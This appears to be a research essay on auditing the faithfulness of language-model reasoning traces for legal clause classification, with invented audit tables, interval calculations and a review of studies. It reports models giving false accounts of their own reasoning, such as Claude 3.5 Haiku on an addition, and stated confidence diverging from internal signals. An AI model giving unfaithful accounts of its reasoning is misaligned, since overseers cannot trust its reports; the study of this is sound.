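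A model that can partly identify its own weaknesses may still not act on that information. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether 16 models could judge their own abilities and use that judgement. On tasks that combined two subjects, every model's average confidence was above 73%, while accuracy was below 54%. Legal classification often combines skills too, such as reading the facts and recalling the rule.

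In another part of *MIRROR*, models could answer a question alone, use a tool or ask for human review. The main measure was how often they went ahead alone and got the answer wrong in subjects where they were weak, which happened 60.0% of the time. Telling the models their own test scores made no significant difference, but an outside program that restricted them in weak subjects lowered the rate to 14.3%. (One table gives a smaller reduction.) Part of this drop is automatic, because a model can't fail alone if the program stops it from answering alone. For contract review, if tests show that a model is weak on arbitration clauses, a fixed rule that sends them all to a lawyer still seems safer than relying on the model to ask for review.

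### Predicting errors, correcting them and reporting reasons

*Metacognition in LLMs* divides metacognition into monitoring, such as judging one's uncertainty, and control, such as changing strategy in response. It finds no agreed definition for language models and cites studies that disagree on whether they have it. Some of the disagreement may come from treating different abilities as one. For legal traces, we need to assess separately whether a model can predict its errors, correct them, and report the reasons behind a label.

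A model can predict its errors without access to what determined its labels. For example, it might have learned that long clauses with several exceptions are difficult, and state lower confidence whenever it reads one. A lawyer who knew the model's record could make the same prediction. The model can also correct an error without such access, by ignoring its first attempt and answering the question again.

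Suppose a model is classifying a clause that offers optional arbitration in the consumer's own country. The word "arbitration" leads it to the provisional label "unfair", and then the word "may", which is common in fair clauses, leads it to change the label to "fair". The reason given in the trace is that the first judgement overlooked the consumer's right to go to court. The model has found and corrected its mistake, and a lawyer would agree with the reason, but that reason didn't determine either label. A model could also accurately report that it relied on the word "arbitration", yet state 95% confidence in the label "unfair" and never correct it.

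Checking a model's self-report requires comparing it with what happened inside the model, or with the effects of changing the input. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which the same model correctly reported its steps when it multiplied the square root of 0.64 by five and rounded down. Its reports are therefore sometimes accurate, but a reader can't tell which ones.

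Li and colleagues tested self-report more directly with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. They chose a direction in a model's hidden states and labelled sentences about moral or immoral behaviour 0 or 1, depending on how strongly each sentence activated that direction. The model saw labelled examples and had to predict the label of a new sentence. Its predictions improved with more examples and were best for a direction linked to morality. They remained well below the theoretical maximum, and Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a subset of their internal activity.

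Even that conclusion may be too strong. The sentence determines the activation, so a model could learn which kinds of sentence get which label without monitoring its internal states. This is especially easy when the label roughly means "moral" or "immoral". A model that can report one simple measurement of its hidden states may still be unable to explain why it called a clause unfair.

A model's stated confidence can also differ from its internal information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' hidden states contain a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that stated confidence follows a separate and almost unrelated direction. Adjusting the hidden states brought the two closer together, so the poor confidence statements did not come from a lack of information.

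Visible self-criticism can still make a trace more convincing. In *Think²*, people compared 580 pairs of traces for mathematics and error-correction tasks and found the three-phase version more trustworthy in 84% of the comparisons that weren't ties. They saw only the text, so their preference is evidence of plausibility. A lawyer may trust a label more because the model appears to have questioned it, even if the criticism had no effect on the label.

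## Combining agreement and faithfulness results on the same cases

Suppose a model's traces match the lawyers' reasons on 70% of clauses, and its labels respond to edits on 54%. Those percentages don't show how often both happen on the same clause. To find out, the researcher has to run both tests on every clause and count each combination of results.

### An invented audit of 200 clauses

A model has correctly labelled 200 clauses "unfair", and each clause has one fact that makes it unfair. One lets the provider close a consumer's account without notice. Two lawyers have confirmed that this clause would be fair if it required thirty days' notice.

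Every trace includes the decisive fact. In 140 cases the trace agrees with the expert because it also connects that fact to the same legal rule, for instance on the ground that the consumer has no time to find another service. The other 60 traces connect the fact to the wrong rule, as a trace would if its objection were that the missing notice lets the provider raise its prices.

Traces that never mention the decisive fact need a separate count, because a changed label would then reveal an omission and count against faithfulness.

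The lawyers score the traces before anyone runs the edits, so that the results can't influence their matching. The researcher then changes the decisive fact, has the model start again from the edited clause, and records whether the label becomes "fair".

| | Label changes | Label stays "unfair" | Total | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trace agrees with the expert** | 77 | 63 | 140 | 55% |
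| **Trace does not agree** | 30 | 30 | 60 | 50% |

With $p_1$ and $p_2$ as the response rates and $n_1$ and $n_2$ as the group sizes, the difference and its 95% interval are

$$p_1 - p_2 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}} = 0.05 \pm 0.15.$$

The true difference could plausibly be anything from 10 points in favour of the traces that don't agree to 20 points in favour of those that do, so this audit neither shows nor rules out that agreement predicts dependence on the cited reason. If the true difference were 5 points, the researcher would need about 1,560 clauses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

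In the top row, 63 clauses kept their labels even after the only good reason for the label was removed. Their traces make up 45% of those a reviewing lawyer would approve. Some of these unchanged labels may come from legal mistakes about the edited clause, such as treating thirty days as too short, so the new traces are worth reading as well.

### Subtracting the paraphrase control

Some of the 107 changed labels would have changed after any rewording. If harmless paraphrases change the label for 21 of the 140 clauses with matching traces (15%) and 15 of the other 60 (25%), subtracting these rates lowers the response rate from 55% to 40% in the first group and from 50% to 25% in the second. The overall response rate falls from 53.5% to 35.5%, and the gap between the groups grows from 5 points to 15.

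That looks much better for agreement, but the control has its own sampling error. If the two kinds of change are independent, the interval is about plus or minus 20 points, which still includes zero. With a different pattern of instability, the subtraction could just as easily have reversed the gap.

The control also changes comparisons between models. In the authority-swap test on Articles 8 and 3 in *Cited but Not Consulted*, Llama-3.1-8B changed its verdict 27.6 points more often than Qwen3-14B. Subtracting each model's paraphrase rate reduces the gap to 18.1 points.

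### How many clauses an audit needs

For a single rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent cases, the approximate 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is 18 points with 30 cases and 5 points with 385. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Each group's margin depends on its own size, so the rate for the 60 clauses without matching traces has a margin of 13 points, however many clauses are in the other group.

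Clauses from one contract are not fully independent, because the same drafter may have used the same phrases throughout. Suppose the 385 clauses come from contracts that supply ten each, and results within a contract have a correlation of 0.1. They then carry about as much information as

$$\frac{385}{1 + 9 \times 0.1} \approx 203$$

independent clauses. Running one clause ten times doesn't add cases either, though it does show how stable the label is.

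### Comparing two prompts

To compare chain-of-thought with metacognitive prompting, the researcher should give both prompts the same clauses. Some clauses are easy to edit successfully and others are not, and using the same set removes much of that variation. Here is another invented result for 200 clauses:

| | Metacognitive: label changes | Metacognitive: label stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Chain-of-thought: label changes** | 80 | 18 |
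| **Chain-of-thought: label stays** | 34 | 68 |

The response rates are 49% for chain-of-thought and 57% for the metacognitive prompt. The 148 clauses on which the prompts gave the same result can't favour either one, so the comparison depends on the 18 and the 34. Calling these $b$ and $c$, the difference is

$$\frac{c-b}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(c-b)^2}{n}} = 0.08 \pm 0.07.$$

If the researcher had treated the results as two separate samples, the margin of error would have been 10 points, and the difference would have looked like possible noise. The agreement results need their own paired table.

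### The clauses the model got wrong

The audit started with only correctly labeled clauses. This is convenient because an edit that makes a clause fair can't change its label to "fair" if the label was already "fair". But leaving out the mislabeled clauses can distort the result.

Suppose agreement and response are unrelated among 400 clauses, with 100 clauses in each of the four combinations. The model labels 95% of the clauses correctly where both are present, 90% where only one is, and 50% where neither is. Keeping only the correctly labeled clauses leaves 95, 90, 90 and 50. The response rate is then 51% for traces that agree and 64% for those that don't, so the selection alone creates a gap of 13 points.

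The direction of the bias is hard to predict. Liu and colleagues found that answers were less faithful to the trace when the model was less certain of them, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets. Dropping wrong labels probably removes many uncertain ones, which would make the model look more faithful than it is. But in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found that fewer traces contained an influential step when the mathematics problems were easy. An audit of only correct labels will include more easy clauses, so it might understate how much the model depends on its reasoning.

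A medical study shows how much faithfulness results can differ between right and wrong answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 100 exam questions, then blanked out one reasoning step at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of removals changed the answer. They report that removals improved predictions more often than they harmed them, yet accuracy fell slightly for all three models. These findings seem to conflict because the first compares rates for groups of very different sizes. ChatGPT-5 had 92 right answers and eight wrong ones, and its published figures imply that removals made about 5% of the right answers wrong and corrected about a third of the wrong ones. Testing only the right answers would have missed this difference, though eight questions are too few to measure it well.

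The researcher should therefore report the cases the model labeled wrongly in a separate table, using edits suited to the label it gave. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), another clinical study, also treats accuracy as a misleading indicator of faithfulness, along with consistency and consensus.

### Evidence on whether agreement predicts faithfulness

No published study appears to have both compared written legal traces with expert explanations and tested the traces' faithfulness case by case. Namazov and colleagues came closest, but they used extracted passages and reported faithfulness as an average for each method. Their results can't show whether the more faithful explanations were the ones the lawyer accepted.

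Outside law, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered questions and explained their answers, and people used each explanation to infer how the model would answer related questions. GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 did not give it.

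People also rated how plausible each explanation was. These ratings had a correlation of 0.012 with how often the readers' predictions were right, compared with 0.388 between different people's plausibility ratings. Each explanation had a limited number of follow-up questions, which would weaken any real correlation, but a correlation this close to zero gives little reason to use plausibility as a guide to how accurate those predictions would be. The models are old, and plausibility is not quite the same as agreement with an expert.

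*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) found a positive correlation between faithfulness and plausibility in tests of six Gemma-2 models. It measured faithfulness by whether the same parts of the input and the same layers influenced both the answer and the explanation. GPT-4o scored plausibility with human-written explanations for reference, so its scores partly reflect agreement with those explanations. Larger models and those trained for chat tended to do better on both measures.

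This correlation is across models, but a lawyer usually has to decide which traces from a single model to trust. Better models could give explanations that are both more plausible and more faithful on average, even if a given model's more plausible explanations were no more likely to be faithful than its others. Yeo and colleagues also urge caution because they had so few models. In *LExT* (2025), a study of medical question answering, Llama and Gemma scored well on both properties, but BioMistral's explanations were highly plausible and much less faithful.

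Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used a calculation much like the four-cell audit, but without human explanations. They compared the internal features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after a trace. They removed the shared features and measured how far the answer's probability fell. Across five models, cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of the time, 1.08 times the base rate. The equivalent ratio in the invented audit is 55% to 53.5%, or 1.03. Both relationships are weak, even though Wang and colleagues compared two measurements from inside the same model.

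An explanation that matches the human one exactly might still score poorly on faithfulness. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) treated passages that people had highlighted as if they were the model's own explanations. Across six datasets, these passages did not reliably score well on faithfulness measures, and their scores varied greatly between models and labels.

One reason may be that the text doesn't show which steps mattered. Du and colleagues restarted mathematical traces 50 times from each step and measured how often the model still reached its original answer. In one trace, two sentences proposed checking for an error, but one made no difference while the other raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

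They then trained language models to identify the influential steps from the text. Of the steps these models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were influential when the final answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% were when it was right. Some of the influential steps behind wrong answers may have been easy to find, because they were often the sentences that stated the answer. But the low figure for right answers suggests that it is hard to judge a correct label by reading its trace.

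### How people use traces

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) ran a controlled study of whether reasoning traces help readers find mistakes. They recruited 50 people through classes at their university. The participants read GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. Some of the reasoning contained a deliberate error in one step.

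| | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct traces | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plan first, then solve | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Split into subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Reusable template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Most common of several answers | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

Participants slightly preferred planning to plain chain-of-thought, but located far fewer of the errors in planning. The false-alarm figures are weaker evidence because each person judged each format only once in this task, so the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% probably comes from about three false alarms. Participants also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.11 to 0.37, depending on the format).

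Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six formats. None were legal problems, and none of the formats asked the model to criticise itself. Finding a false step is also different from finding an unfaithful one.

Other studies give mixed evidence on how much presentation matters. Participants in Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), *Seeing the Reasoning*, said they used written reasons mainly to check outputs and decide how far to trust them, but the format had no significant effect. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten LSAT-style problems. People who saw a summary of the model's reasoning did no better than those who saw only its answer. The study also links the traces' appeal to readers' overestimates of their own performance, and suggests having people reason for themselves first. A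 reviewing lawyer could do this by noting a label and a main reason before reading the trace.

### What an auditor may claim

The table applies the distinction in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* to audit results. "Responsive" means that labels change clearly more often after valid fact edits than after paraphrases.

| Result | The auditor may claim | The auditor may not claim |
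|---|---|---|
| High agreement, no faithfulness test | The traces give reasons that lawyers would give | The reasons explain the labels |
| High agreement, responsive labels | The labels usually depend on the facts cited | The model needed its written steps |
| High agreement, unresponsive labels | The traces are useful drafts for a lawyer to check | A good trace makes its label safer to accept |
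| Low agreement, responsive labels | The labels depend on the facts cited, but the legal reasons are poor or unusual | The traces meet a professional standard |
| Low agreement, unresponsive labels | The audit found no support for using the traces | The labels are wrong |
| Labels also change when only the trace is edited | The written steps can influence the label | The trace includes everything that mattered |
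| No clear link between agreement and response | The audit did not show that agreement identifies dependable traces | No link exists |

These claims cover only the model, prompt and kind of clause in the audit. If few edits change the model's answers, its labels also need checking, because a model that calls nearly every clause "unfair" will rarely change its answer whatever the edit. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) found that models giving nearly the same label every time, along with low accuracy, limited its own faithfulness tests.

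A published audit should disclose at least:

- the number of clauses at the start, and how many the researcher dropped for wrong labels, invalid edits or unreadable answers
- the rule for agreement, who applied it, and the scores for the second lawyer and the shuffled baseline
- the counts in all four cells, with separate results for each correct label and for clauses the model got wrong
- the response rates for fact edits and paraphrases, with their intervals and the number of contracts the clauses came from
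- the exact prompts, model version and settings, and whether the lawyers read the full trace or a summary
- which of these choices the researcher made before seeing the results
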